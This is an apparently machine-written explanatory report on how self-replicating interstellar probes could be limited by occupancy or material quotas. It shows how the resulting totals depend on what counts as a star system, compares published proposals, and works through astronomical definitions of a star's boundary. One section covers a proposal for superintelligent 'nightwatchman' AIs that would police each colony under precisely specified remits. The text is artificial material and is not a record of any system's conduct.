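# What counts as one star system when self-replicating probes must limit their numbers

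## What are occupancy and quota rules for self-replicating probes?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft, or a group of machines, that travels to another star, mines a moon, asteroid or comet there to build copies of itself, and launches the copies to further stars, where they repeat the process. Nobody has built one. Because the number of probes could grow very fast, most people who write about them want some limit on copying. Two kinds of limit depend on the probe's surroundings. An occupancy rule forbids or limits copying in a place that already holds probes, for instance "no more than five per star system". A quota rule limits how much local material the probes may turn into copies, for instance "no more than one per cent of the local asteroids". Applying these rules requires defining where a star system ends and which asteroids are local.

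The idea of self-replicating machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could build other machines, including copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Michael Arbib with first suggesting in the scientific literature, in 1974, that such machines could explore the stars. They are attractive mainly because the senders pay for only the first probe or the first few, which then build the rest using material from distant moons and comets. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that the strategy is rational whether the senders want knowledge or military intelligence.

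*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the most detailed early design. A fuelled vehicle of about 10.7 million tonnes lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years, the seed's robots build more robots until they form a factory of 346,000 tonnes, which then takes another 500 years to build one new probe. Building the factory first is faster, because the landed machines alone would need 390,000 years to build a probe.

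The number of occupied star systems grows in the same way. The website Centauri Dreams reports an example by the physicist Gregory Matloff in which probes occupy two star systems after 500,000 years and 68.7 billion after 18 million years. The number doubles every 500,000 years, 36 times in all, so probes reach half of the 68.7 billion systems in the last 500,000 years (own calculation).

Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would release self-replicating probes, because a mutated line might go on copying until it had converted the whole Galaxy into probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that good engineering can keep copying errors rare. Putting one probe at each star takes roughly 100 billion copyings, whereas a human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions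 in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. This dispute is about probes that break their instructions. Reliable copying does not help when probes follow their instructions exactly but the instructions are vague, because every copy inherits the same vagueness. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that advanced civilisations would permit only "controlled, slow, auditable" replication, but replication can be audited only against precise rules.

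### Four kinds of limit

Designers can cap the number of generations, the number of offspring per probe, the number of probes per place, or the material that probes consume.

A cap on generations stops replication a fixed number of generations after the original probe. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes building the cap into hardware modeled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. The probe's stored instructions have a tail of blank memory cells. Each round of copying begins by physically removing one memory cell, and the copy inherits the shortened tail. Copying stops when no cells remain in the tail.

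A cap on offspring limits how many copies any one probe or its factory makes. Freitas and Merkle note that a simple counter could cut the power to the copying machinery after a set number of cycles. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, suggests using deeply embedded software to limit each factory's output or the number of generations.

That "or" is a weak point. Freitas and Merkle observe that a cap on generations gives no complete protection against runaway copying unless offspring per generation have a cap too, and vice versa. Suppose the rule permits only one generation after the original but sets no limit on offspring. The original can then turn out daughters for as long as it lasts, and none of them is ever a granddaughter. Now suppose each probe may have only one daughter, with no limit on generations. The line never ends, and the total grows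 by one at every step forever. Only with both numbers fixed, at *m* offspring per parent and *G* generations, does the sum come to a definite figure:

total = 1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*G*

In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) fix both numbers in their model's probe design, so the number of stars the mission can reach is set before launch.

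A cap of two offspring and thirteen generations allows totals almost a hundred times apart, depending on whether "two offspring" means two in a lifetime or two per generation. If each parent has two daughters and then stops for good, the sum above gives 16,383 probes (own calculation). Ellery instead uses the formula (1 + *r*)^*i*, in which every existing probe, including parents and grandparents, makes *r* more in each of *i* generations. This gives 3^13, or about 1.6 million. Ellery also warns that allowing more than one offspring per generation requires an extra counter, and that a fault in this counter could itself set off uncontrolled copying.

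Still, both of these caps are practical because a probe can check them by counting events inside itself, without a map or any knowledge of other probes. But these counts don't reflect what has happened elsewhere. If many probes fail on the way, the lineage may die out with most stars unvisited. If several branches of the lineage head for the same star, they can all copy themselves there without exceeding the caps.

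An occupancy rule solves both problems. A later arrival may fill a place left vacant by a broken probe, and copying stops where the place is full, whatever the newcomer's generation. A quota rule is also appealing because it ties the number of copies to what the surroundings can supply. Freitas gives a reason to want such a limit. If the seed on his moon grew for 1,500 years instead of 500, its factory would use up the entire moon in 33 years. But both rules require the probe to measure something outside itself. An occupancy rule needs a *unit*, which is whatever it counts as one place, and a quota rule needs a *stock*, which is the body of material of which the quota is a share.

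### How the total depends on the unit and the stock

For an occupancy rule the arithmetic is short. If the rule allows *c* probes in each unit, and there are *U* units within reach, then

total = *c* × *U*

The formula counts only settled probes, so probes in flight are extra. It holds only if a probe that finds every place full makes no copies. Designers choose *c* and can make it as exact as they like, so all the vagueness in the total comes from *U*.

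The Sun's neighbourhood shows how much that can matter. *Multiplicity of stellar systems in the solar neighbourhood* (2025) lists 541 stars, brown dwarfs and exoplanets in 336 systems within 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years) of the Sun. Brown dwarfs are heavier than planets but too light to shine as stars do; exoplanets are planets outside the Solar System. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2023) divides the same total into 371 stars, 85 brown dwarfs and 85 exoplanets. A cap of five probes per unit gives the following totals (own calculation).

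| What counts as one unit | Units within 10 parsecs | Total at five probes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A system | 336 | 1,680 |
| A star | 371 | 1,855 |
| A star or brown dwarf | 456 | 2,280 |
| A star, brown dwarf or exoplanet | 541 | 2,705 |

The largest total exceeds the smallest by 61 per cent, though the cap and the objects are the same. A cap per star also does not settle what a probe may do at a brown dwarf that orbits no star. Material that a definition places in no unit is *unassigned matter*, and a self-replicating machine may be able to exploit it.

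Designers are uncertain both about how many stars and systems exist and about what counts as a unit. Astronomers revise their counts of nearby systems; an earlier version of the list, *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2021), had 540 objects in 339 systems. Estimates for the whole Galaxy are far less certain, with Wiley assuming about 100 billion stars and Barlow about 400 billion. This makes the designers' forecast of the total unreliable, but a probe can still apply the rule at a star without knowing how many others exist. Uncertainty about what counts as a unit is worse because it affects the probe at every stop, and better telescopes can't remove it. In the nearby sample, the choice of unit changes the count by up to 205, whereas revision changed the count of systems by only three.

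A quota works the same way with one more term. If probes may use a share *q* of a stock of mass *S*, and each copy uses up a mass *k*, then

total = *q* × *S* ÷ *k*

Freitas estimates that a moon 100 kilometres across could supply about 40,000 probes. A quota of one per cent of that moon would allow 400. A quota of one per cent of ten such moons would allow 4,000, and a probe could take the material for all 4,000 from one moon (own calculation).

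The quota must also define "use" carefully. For each probe, the factory in this design digs through about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms of ore, mostly to get rare elements, and most of that ore becomes waste. The finished probe has a mass of only 5.6 × 10⁸ kilograms without its fuel. If the quota counted only the material in finished probes, it would have no effect, because one per cent of the moon would allow about 43 million probes, roughly a thousand times more than the whole moon could supply (own calculation).

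### Some astronomy

Astronomers measure distances around a star in astronomical units (au). One au is about the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and *Astronomical distance scales in the Gaia era* (2019) recounts that it has been fixed at exactly 149,597,870,700 metres since 2012. For distances between stars, astronomers use the parsec (pc), which IAU (2015), a resolution of the International Astronomical Union, gives as exactly 648,000/π au, or about 206,265 au (3.26 light-years). Pluto orbits between about 30 and 50 au from the Sun, while the nearest other star is more than a parsec away. Most of the difficulty about units comes from the gap between these two scales.

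An object is *bound* to a star when the star's gravity holds it, so that it cannot leave without gaining energy. An unbound object moves fast enough to escape. The escape speed is √(2*GM*/*r*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the star and *r* the distance from it. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the escape speed is 42 kilometres per second. At 100,000 au it is about 130 metres per second (own calculation), so a weak pull from a passing star can free an object. The Galaxy's gravity also interferes, and the distance at which its tide matches the star's pull is the *tidal radius*.

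Many stars are bound to other stars. *Characterisation of all known multiple stellar systems within 10 pc* (2026) lists 92 multiple systems in that volume: 68 doubles, 19 triples, 3 quadruples and 2 quintuples. Some pairs nearly touch, while the stars in *wide binaries* are thousands of au apart or more. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (2023) gives its volunteers astronomers' working definition of a system, which is a host star and any companions in orbit around it. It also describes establishing how many members each system has as a difficult step. The definition works well for a catalogue, where a mistake can be corrected in the next edition, but it doesn't set an outer edge for a system or cover comets.

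Comets matter because they are raw material for probes. Astronomers think a shell of icy bodies, the *Oort cloud*, surrounds the Sun. They have not seen it directly, but infer it from comets that fall inwards from all directions. Other stars may have similar clouds. NASA's *Oort Cloud Facts* puts the inner edge of the Sun's cloud between 2,000 and 5,000 au from the Sun and the outer edge between 10,000 and 100,000 au, with hundreds of billions or even trillions of bodies inside. Because the estimates of the outer edge span a factor of ten, the cloud's volume is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.

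A *rogue planet* is a planet-sized body that orbits no star. An *interstellar object* is a comet or asteroid bound to no star, and it keeps that name while passing through a star system. The Solar System has probably produced many interstellar objects. According to NASA, the leading account of the Oort cloud is that the young planets threw some icy bodies out of the Solar System and others only as far as the cloud. The cloud may also have captured bodies that formed around other stars, so an object may now orbit a different star from the one it formed around.

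### From a sentence to a test

A probe usually cannot ask what an unclear rule was meant to cover. Even in Barlow's scheme, which keeps the probes under direction from Earth, a probe 20 light-years away would wait 40 years for an answer, and later probes travel up to 100 light-years in one hop. The designers must therefore turn the rule into a test that the probe can apply on arrival, using what its instruments can measure: positions, speeds, masses, and signals from other probes. Two probes that apply the test to the same comet from different directions should get the same result, or each may treat the comet as part of a different unit.

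Suppose a probe comes to rest beside a comet 80,000 au from a faint star. The faint star and a brighter one slowly orbit each other. Five probes are already working at the brighter star, and the rule allows five per star system. Whether the new probe may copy itself depends on whether the comet belongs to the faint star, to the pair or to neither, and on whether the two stars count as one system. The designers have to settle both questions before launch, in a form that a computer can evaluate.

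## What unit do published proposals assume?

The published proposals give no answer for a probe beside that comet. Most of them count stars or star systems without defining either term, as if any machine arriving at a star would know how far the system reaches and whether a companion star belongs to it. The writers mostly wanted to know how fast probes could spread, whether extraterrestrials exist, or who should govern distant settlements, and a rough unit is good enough for those questions. Hardly any of them set out to limit copying in a particular place.

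### Counting stars

The earliest schemes treat each star as a destination. Freitas's 1980 design puts one factory at each star that a probe visits. Also in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler used the same kind of probe to argue that extraterrestrial intelligence does not exist. He reasoned that a civilisation that launched such probes would in time have them at every star in the Galaxy, including the Sun, and nobody has found any here. His argument requires only that one probe reach the Solar System, so it doesn't matter whether Alpha Centauri, a nearby system of three stars, gets one visit or three.

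The choice of unit would matter more for Freitas's factory. A probe sent to a double star needs one suitable moon, around either star. Under a rule of one factory per star, a second probe sent to the companion would need another moon, and the pair would end up with two factories. Barlow points out that a factory built over a longer period could make 1,000 probes.

A true occupancy rule appears in the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill's 1981 book *2081*, where an imaginary people explore the whole Galaxy with probes called Replicators. Each Replicator switches on a beacon when it reaches a star system, then checks the neighbouring systems for other Replicators and builds a copy only for a system where it finds none. This limits each system to one probe, and a Replicator can apply the limit from a distance by looking for beacons. But the result depends on what it counts as a neighbouring system.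 Two stars orbiting each other 10,000 au apart look like separate points of light from a few light-years away. A Replicator that lists points of light would send a probe to each star, while one that first works out which stars orbit each other would send a single probe to the pair.

Barlow's exploration scheme is more developed. Its closest equivalent to an occupancy rule is the remark that the mission needs only "a few probes per star", meaning one plus a margin for accidents. Barlow says this while arguing that the probes would leave most local material untouched. The remark is an estimate of the mission's needs, and a probe could not use it as an instruction to stop.

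The scheme begins with probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars. Each carries exploring robots and a slow assembler, which makes the parts for a large factory. About 1,000 years after arrival, the factory starts sending 1,000 to 10,000 new probes to stars up to 100 light-years away. Their descendants repeat the process for about 1,000 generations. Barlow counts some 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth and expects "some useful duplication" in covering them. With these ranges, the first colonies could launch as few as 10,000 probes, which is less than one per star, or as many as a million, which is about 67 per star (own calculation). The ranges are only illustrative, but they show how much the scheme relies on the colonies dividing the work among themselves.

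In Barlow's proposal, the probes survey their surroundings with telescopes and agree by radio which probe goes where. Barlow also sorts the later colonies into two groups. At an "end node", the probe builds a factory and explores but sends nothing further, while a "branch node" launches new probes. The proposal maps the stars as a graph in which every star is a point and a line joins any two stars less than 100 light-years apart. Read literally, this makes a double star two points, with a factory at each. If one star were a branch node and the other an end node, whether a factory on a comet between them was allowed to launch probes would depend on which star the comet belonged to.

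Barlow does not say whether the unit is a star or a system, and the wording shifts between the two. After the first million or so systems, each branch node would send about 10 full probes to found new colonies, and stripped-down probes without the assembler to all the *stars* in its patch. A full probe would follow to any *system* that deserved a closer look. Barlow expects this to cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, or from some 400 billion to 400 million (own calculation).

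Leaving out the assembler is also the scheme's best protection against a poorly defined unit, because a machine without an assembler cannot copy itself, however it interprets its instructions. Barlow's suggested software limit on the number of probes a factory may build gives less protection because it applies to each factory separately. Two factories in a double star could together build twice as many probes as one.

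Human supervision would catch some mistakes. The first colonies ask Earth every 100 years whether to continue, and if they get no yes for 1,000 years, they pass on an order to build no more probes. Someone on Earth could notice that the probes were treating every double star as two places and send a correction. The correction would reach colonies within 100 light-years in at most a century, but those on the far side of the Galaxy would wait tens of thousands of years.

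### Counting volumes of space

Another suggestion limits probes by density instead of by star. Probes would keep in touch by radio and stop copying above a set density, such as five probes per cubic parsec. The idea appears in general reference writing about self-replicating spacecraft with no author or paper attached, so its origin is unclear. It is usually compared to the Hayflick limit, the number of times a human cell can divide before it stops. The comparison is poor because the Hayflick limit depends on a cell line's past divisions, much like a cap on generations, while a density cap depends on how many neighbours a probe has. The same writing offers an alternative cap of ten million copies within a century, but no probe could check this across the Galaxy because a radio signal travels only 100 light-years in that time.

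A cubic parsec has an exact size, unlike a star system. But stars are so thinly spread that a cap of five probes per cubic parsec would allow many probes per system. The sphere within 10 parsecs of the Sun has a volume of about 4,190 cubic parsecs and holds 336 systems, so the cap would allow nearly 21,000 probes there, or about 62 per system (own calculation). The density cap also covers matter that a cap per star would miss, such as stray comets or the interstellar gas from which some probes might copy themselves.

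The suggestion does not specify where to draw the cubic parsec. A probe could draw a sphere around itself, with a radius of about 128,000 au (own calculation). Two probes in different places would then draw different spheres, so one might count four others and copy itself while its neighbour counted five and did not. A fixed grid of cells, shared by all the probes, would give them the same answer, but a cell boundary could run between the two stars of a wide binary and give each star its own allowance. A star moving at 20 kilometres per second relative to the grid would also cross a cell one parsec wide in about 49,000 years (own calculation), taking its probes out of one count and into another.

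harsimony (2022), in *Georgism in Space*, met the same trouble with moving objects while designing a tax. Georgism, named after the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, holds that people should own what they make, while the value of land belongs to everyone and should be taxed for the common benefit. harsimony extends "land" to three things in space: useful energy, matter, and physical space itself. Whoever uses up energy would pay a fee on extraction. Matter can be recycled, so its holders would pay something more like rent, according to the elements they hold and regardless of what they have built from them. Owners of physical space would pay according to the rent it could earn.

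The third tax needs plots with boundaries, but a plot on a spinning planet moves through space. harsimony proposes letting people own regions of space-time, so the owner of a piece of space in orbit would own it at its present location and all its future ones. A commenter, philh, objected that this requires predicting the motions of many bodies that pull on each other, which might be possible for thousands of years ahead but not for millions. The predictions would also fail if someone deliberately moved a large mass.

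harsimony gave way on the local problem. Within a star system, it might be better to define plots by the planets. One person could own an acre at the north pole of Mars, and another could own all of L4, a region that keeps its place ahead of a planet in its orbit. Nobody could own a stationary piece of space. If orbits were predictable for 1,000 years, the register could update itself every 100 years or so, and local courts could settle what remained. A second commenter, M. Y. Zuo, thought 100 years far too long without huge buffer zones around each claim, and suggested that 100 hours might work. That is much too gloomy about planets, whose positions astronomers already calculate thousands of years ahead, though small bodies that pass close to planets are harder to predict.

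Because stars are so far apart, harsimony found it hard to think of a case where ownership between star systems would be ambiguous. Even when the Milky Way and Andromeda collide, few if any stars will hit each other. Neighbours with conflicting claims could renegotiate them.

This reply works for stars that are far apart with little between them, but not for a pair of stars that orbit each other or the comets around both. Two claims can overlap even when the stars stay tens of thousands of astronomical units apart, so it is also irrelevant that stars rarely collide. Renegotiation requires owners who have their own interests and can at least exchange messages. A lone probe at a comet has only its instructions, and any probe it might negotiate with is a copy with the same instructions.

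The tax plan needs each star system to have an edge for two further reasons. Each system would have its own balance of payments, settled with its neighbours, and the "empty passages" between systems would be common property. harsimony does not define this edge, but a figure in the comments comes close. In an argument with Zuo about weapons, harsimony says a projectile at half the speed of light would take two to three years to travel from the outer edge of the Oort cloud to the Earth. That places the cloud's edge between about 63,000 and 95,000 au (own calculation), within the range that NASA gives. If the nearest star had a comet cloud of similar size, the two clouds would cover between about half and 70 per cent of the line between it and the Sun (own calculation), so much of the "empty" passage would contain comets.

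### Counting jurisdictions

The most recent proposals put an enforcer in each system. They start from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors that recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). One of its supplements, a plan for governing space, suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star system might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from launching probes to "seize space resources that belong to others".

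A rule against seizing what belongs to others needs owners and boundaries. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical reply, describes the supplement as picturing permanent property rights over cosmic resources, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. Whether a double star is one system or two hardly matters when trading whole galaxies, but it does matter at the scale of a single colony, where the nightwatchman works.

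In August 2026, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by the research organisation Forethought, developed the suggestion into a fuller plan. Forethought argues that punishment cannot work across interstellar distances, because news of an offence and the response to it both take too long. Meanwhile, a single rogue system could waste resources in a race to grab more, cause suffering on an enormous scale or, if physics allows it, destroy everything around it. Forethought therefore proposes giving each inhabited star system its own enforcer, or nightwatchman, strong enough that nobody there could challenge it. The nightwatchman would monitor the growth of industry and the creation of new AIs, and would let no probe leave the system unless it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any rules against racing.

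Forethought's plan does not set a number of probes per system, so it is not an occupancy rule, though a nightwatchman could enforce such a rule. The plan depends on knowing when a probe has left the system, but Forethought does not define a star system.

If two stars 10,000 au apart, with a colony at one of them, count as one system, a probe crossing to the second star has not left the system and needs no nightwatchman of its own. The existing nightwatchman would have to control a place 58 light-days away, so an order sent in answer to a report would arrive almost four months after the event (own calculation). That might be quick enough against a factory that takes centuries to build, but far too slow to stop a launch, unless the nightwatchman already had machines at the second star. If the stars count as two systems, every probe that crosses must carry a copy of the nightwatchman, and the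 plan needs another rule for the comets between the two systems.

Communication delay could set another kind of boundary. Forethought's notes cite Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. Light travels about 16,000 au in three months (own calculation). A jurisdiction of that radius would include all the Sun's planets and the inner part of the Oort cloud, but not comets further away. It would keep some wide binaries together and split others. Forethought does not propose this as a boundary, and adds that nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

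According to another note, the plan is stricter than it needs to be, since probes that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating equipment pose no threat. Exempting slow probes would be dangerous in a rule about copying, because a self-replicating machine could drift very slowly from comet to comet through the outskirts of a system, where the system's edge is least clear.

Letting a superintelligent enforcer work out what the designers meant by "star system" in each odd case would strain Forethought's condition that nightwatchmen have "precisely specified remits", because the enforcer would be deciding how far its own territory reaches. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. It also warns that if the code is too minimal, rogue actors will "route around the letter of the law", and an undefined border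 would give them an obvious way to do it. The plan allows for updates, so legitimate authorities could send a better definition later, but only to settlements that their messages could still reach. The space supplement does leave at least one hard question to later AI. A reader's comment on *AI 2040* quotes it as expecting that advanced AI may have to "figure out the precise bounds" of torture and slavery.

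### The same double star under each proposal

The table applies the proposals to one pair of stars, 10,000 au apart and far from any others. The interpretations of the proposals are this report's own, including treating "a few" probes per star as three.

| Proposal | If the pair is one unit | If the pair is two units |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas: one factory per star visited | 1 factory | 2 factories |
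| O'Neill: one Replicator per star system | 1 Replicator | 2 Replicators |
| Barlow: a few probes per star | 3 probes | 6 probes |
| Density cap: five probes per cubic parsec, on a fixed grid | 5 probes, if one cell holds both stars | 10 probes, if a cell wall runs between them |
| Forethought: an enforcer in each inhabited system | Probes cross between the stars without a new nightwatchman | Every probe that crosses carries one |
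| harsimony: a tax balance for each star system | One balance | Two balances, with common property in between |

For the proposals that count machines, counting each star instead of each system doubles the result for this pair. The effect is smaller over a whole region because many stars have no companion. The 456 stars and brown dwarfs within 10 parsecs form 336 systems, so about a quarter are extra members of a system already counted. If the same share holds for the 15,000 stars that Barlow places within 100 light-years, a factory at every star would mean about 4,000 more factories than one in every system (own calculation).

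## Where does one star's territory end?

Counting factories per star or per system requires a boundary between one star's surroundings and the next star's. Astronomers have drawn several such boundaries, mostly to decide when a star has lost a comet or a companion. Five of them could mark where one star's territory ends: a fixed radius, the midpoint between neighbouring stars, the surface where two stars pull equally hard, the tidal radius, and a test of whether an object has enough energy to leave.

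The Sun and Alpha Centauri are a convenient test case. They are about 1.34 parsecs (4.4 light-years) apart, and Alpha Centauri's two main stars together have about twice the Sun's mass. Its third star, Proxima Centauri, adds only about six per cent to that mass, so the calculations below omit it.

### Boundaries drawn by distance alone

A fixed radius is the simplest choice. *Binary asteroid scattering around white dwarfs* (2023) counts a body as ejected once it is more than 240,000 au from its star, a white dwarf of 0.6 solar masses. The region that the star can hold against the Galaxy's tide extends that far only along its longest axis. It extends 160,000 au along the other two axes, so a sphere with a radius of 240,000 au has more than twice the region's volume (own calculation).

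Correa-Otto and Calandra (2019), in *The stability in the most external region of the Oort Cloud*, base a much smaller radius on which comets survive. They simulated three clouds of a million comets each for five billion years, under the Galaxy's tide and the pulls of passing stars. About half the comets whose orbits began with an average radius of 20,000 au were still bound at the end, compared with fewer than five per cent of those beyond 65,000 au. They propose 65,000 au as the cloud's outer limit. The comet where the imaginary probe came to rest, 80,000 au from its star, lies outside that limit but inside NASA's largest figure, 100,000 au. A single radius would also not suit all stars, because heavy stars hold more distant comets than light ones do.

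The midpoint rule assigns every point in space to the nearest star, so the Sun's territory ends 0.67 parsecs away in the direction of Alpha Centauri. This leaves no gaps or overlaps, and the 336 systems within 10 parsecs would get about 12.5 cubic parsecs each on average (own calculation). But a faint star gets as much room as a heavy one in the same position, and the boundaries move quickly as the stars pass one another. A comet 0.6 parsecs from the Sun takes about 44 million years to orbit once. At the rate of close passages that Correa-Otto and Calandra cite from recent star surveys, another star would come closer to the comet than the Sun is about 300 times during that orbit (own calculation).

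### Equal pull

The third candidate accounts for mass by placing the boundary where the two stars' gravity is equally strong. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so a star with twice the mass pulls equally hard from √2 times as far away. Between the Sun and Alpha Centauri, that point is 1.34 ÷ (1 + √2), or about 0.555 parsecs, from the Sun.

The Moon orbits the Earth even though the Sun pulls it more than twice as hard as the Earth does, so equal pull can't define where a body's territory ends. Souami, Cresson and colleagues (2020), in *On the local and global properties of the gravitational spheres of influence*, calculate that the Earth's pull matches the Sun's at 0.00173 au from the Earth, or about 259,000 kilometres. The Moon orbits farther out, at 0.00257 au. It stays because the Sun pulls the Earth almost equally, so the two bodies move around the Sun together. Only the difference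 between the Sun's pull on the Moon and its pull on the Earth works to separate them.

The same mistake is much larger when the Sun's pull is compared with the whole Galaxy's. Souami and colleagues find that the two are equal only 0.016 parsecs (about 3,300 au) from the Sun, which would put nearly all of the Oort cloud outside the Solar System. They compare this distance with two other traditional boundaries. The first, from the eighteenth-century astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, is based on how much each body disturbs an orbit around the other, and lies at 0.22 parsecs. The second is the edge of the Hill sphere, the region where stable orbits are possible, at 0.87 parsecs. The Hill sphere has about 160,000 times the volume of the equal-pull sphere (own calculation), though people loosely call all three a body's "sphere of influence".

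### The tidal radius

A star's tidal radius is the radius of its Hill sphere in the Galaxy. In *The Evolution of Wide Binary Stars*, Jiang and Tremaine (2009) derive it for two stars, and their equations also describe a star and a comet.

The derivation uses a frame of reference that turns with the star as it circles the Galaxy. At the star itself, the Galaxy's inward pull exactly balances the outward centrifugal push. A comet that is a distance *x* further from the Galactic centre feels a weaker pull and a stronger push, which leaves an outward acceleration of 4Ω*Ax*. A comet on the inner side feels the same acceleration towards the centre. Against this, the star pulls the comet back with an acceleration of *GM*/*x*². The two are equal at

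*r* = [*GM*/(4Ω*A*)]^(1/3)

Here *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the combined mass of the two bodies, which for a comet is practically the star's mass. Ω is the rate at which the star circles the Galaxy. Near the Sun it is 9.56 × 10⁻¹⁶ radians per second, or one circuit in about 208 million years. *A* is the Oort constant, −½*R*(dΩ/d*R*), which measures how quickly Ω falls with distance *R* from the Galactic centre. Near the Sun it is 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁶ per second.

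With these values, the Sun's tidal radius is 1.35 parsecs, or about 278,000 au (own calculation). Jiang and Tremaine give 1.70 parsecs for two solar masses, which is a good enough estimate for Alpha Centauri. The tidal radius scales with the cube root of mass, so even a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass has a tidal radius of 0.63 parsecs.

The formula gives one radius, but the region extends further in some directions than in others. In the turning frame, the tide stretches it along the line to the Galactic centre, has no effect along the star's path, and squeezes it towards the plane of the Galaxy's disc. *Star Clusters in Evolving Galaxies* (2018) describes a flattened, lemon-like shape and calls the tidal radius "an ill-defined concept". Veras and Evans (2012), in *Exoplanets Beyond the Solar Neighbourhood*, approximate the shape by an ellipsoid. For a star like the Sun, the ellipsoid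 extends from the star in both directions by 1.39 parsecs along the line to the Galactic centre, 0.93 parsecs along the star's path and 0.72 parsecs perpendicular to the disc. Its volume is 3.9 cubic parsecs, 38 per cent of the volume of a sphere with a radius of 1.35 parsecs (own calculation).

Published values for the Sun also differ. *Permanent Capture into the Solar System* (Belbruno and Green, 2024) gives 3.81 light-years, or 1.17 parsecs, because it treats the mass of the inner Galaxy as a single point at its centre. The real mass is spread out, and treating it as a point makes the outward tide 50 per cent stronger for the same orbital speed. This shortens the radius by about 13 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the difference from 1.35 parsecs (own calculation). The value of 0.87 parsecs from Souami and colleagues is too small because they also use a central point and give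 it too much mass. That mass would make the Sun circle the Galaxy at about 360 kilometres per second (own calculation), but the measured speed is nearer 236.

### Energy, and why crossing the line does not settle the matter

The fifth candidate boundary depends on an object's speed as well as its position, unlike the previous four. In its simplest form, the only test is whether the object is moving more slowly than the star's escape speed at that distance. Peñarrubia (2020), in *Creation/destruction of ultra-wide binaries in tidal streams*, uses this test to identify new pairs of stars, but notes that it neglects the gravity of everything else.

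The more complete test uses the Jacobi constant, which is the sum of an object's energy of motion in the rotating frame, its energy in the star's gravity and its energy in the Galaxy's tide. The sum stays the same as the object moves, unless a third body disturbs it. The last two terms can be pictured as a bowl with the star at the bottom and two notches in the rim, one facing the Galactic centre and one facing away. The notches are at the tidal radius, and their height is the critical value of the Jacobi constant. An object inside the bowl cannot get out if its Jacobi constant is below this value. If it is above, the object can leave, but only through a notch, and it may circle for a very long time before it reaches one.

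Jiang and Tremaine call a pair bound only if it is inside the rim and its Jacobi constant is below the critical value. The second condition is not enough alone, because an object far outside the rim can also have a low Jacobi constant.

The plain test and the Jacobi test can give very different results. A comet halfway to the Sun's tidal radius, in the direction of the Sun's motion around the Galaxy, is bound at any speed below 113 metres per second under the plain test, but only below 56 under the Jacobi test (own calculation). Correa-Otto and Calandra found ejected comets beyond the tidal radius that were moving more slowly than the Sun's escape speed. Under the plain test, these comets would still be bound to the Sun.

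In Jiang and Tremaine's simulations of 50,000 pairs at a time, many pairs with enough energy to escape still stayed within the tidal radius for billions of years, mostly at around half that radius. When the simulation ran for another 40 billion years without passing stars, the number of these pairs fell only in proportion to time to the power −0.1, so a tenfold increase in time removes about a fifth of them (own calculation). Stars that do separate drift apart slowly. Shaya and Olling (2010), in *Very Wide Binaries and Other Comoving Stellar Companions*, searched a catalogue of stars within 100 parsecs and found about 300 likely companions between 1 and 8 parsecs apart, some of which were probably once pairs.

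Objects can also stay bound from outside the tidal radius. Makarov (2011), in *Stability, chaos and entrapment of stars in very wide pairs*, simulated two stars of 1 and 0.72 solar masses, whose tidal radius is 355,000 au. They started 400,000 au apart, 13 per cent beyond that radius, and never moved further apart in 10 billion years. They were separated along the pair's path around the Galaxy, where the tidal boundary is only two-thirds as far out, so they started at about 1.7 times the boundary's distance in that direction (own calculation). Such orbits must run opposite to the Galaxy's rotation, so that the Coriolis force, a sideways force in the rotating frame, holds the stars together.

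Near the limit of these stable orbits, tiny differences decide whether a pair stays together. One of Makarov's simulated pairs lasted the full 10 billion years, while another, whose starting speed differed by less than a fifth of a millimetre per second, broke up after 3.3 billion. The simulations leave out passing stars and motion above or below the Galaxy's disc, so few real pairs will probably last that long at such distances. But they show that the tide alone does not remove everything beyond the tidal radius.

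Passing stars also keep changing which objects are bound. Correa-Otto and Calandra describe an "unbound Oort cloud" of comets that have enough energy to leave but have not yet left. Each passing star moves some comets into this group and others out of it. Correa-Otto and Calandra conclude that no exact limit of stability exists. *A halo of trapped interstellar matter surrounding the solar system* (2022) likewise calls the boundary with the Galaxy "blurred", because the Sun both captures interstellar material and loses its own.

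### The Sun and Alpha Centauri compared

The table shows how far the Sun's territory extends towards Alpha Centauri under each definition, and the volume of a sphere with that radius (own calculation).

| Boundary | Distance from the Sun (parsecs) | Volume of the sphere (cubic parsecs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 65,000 au | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Fixed radius of 100,000 au | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Equal pull | 0.555 | 0.72 |
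| Midpoint | 0.67 | 1.26 |
| Tidal radius | 1.35 | 10.3 |
| Energy test | Depends on the object's speed | No fixed volume |

The tidal sphere has about 14 times the volume of the equal-pull sphere and about 80 times that of the smallest fixed sphere. This comparison uses spheres for simplicity, but the midpoint boundary is a flat plane. The equal-pull surface curves around the Sun and would close 3.2 parsecs away on the far side if there were no other stars.

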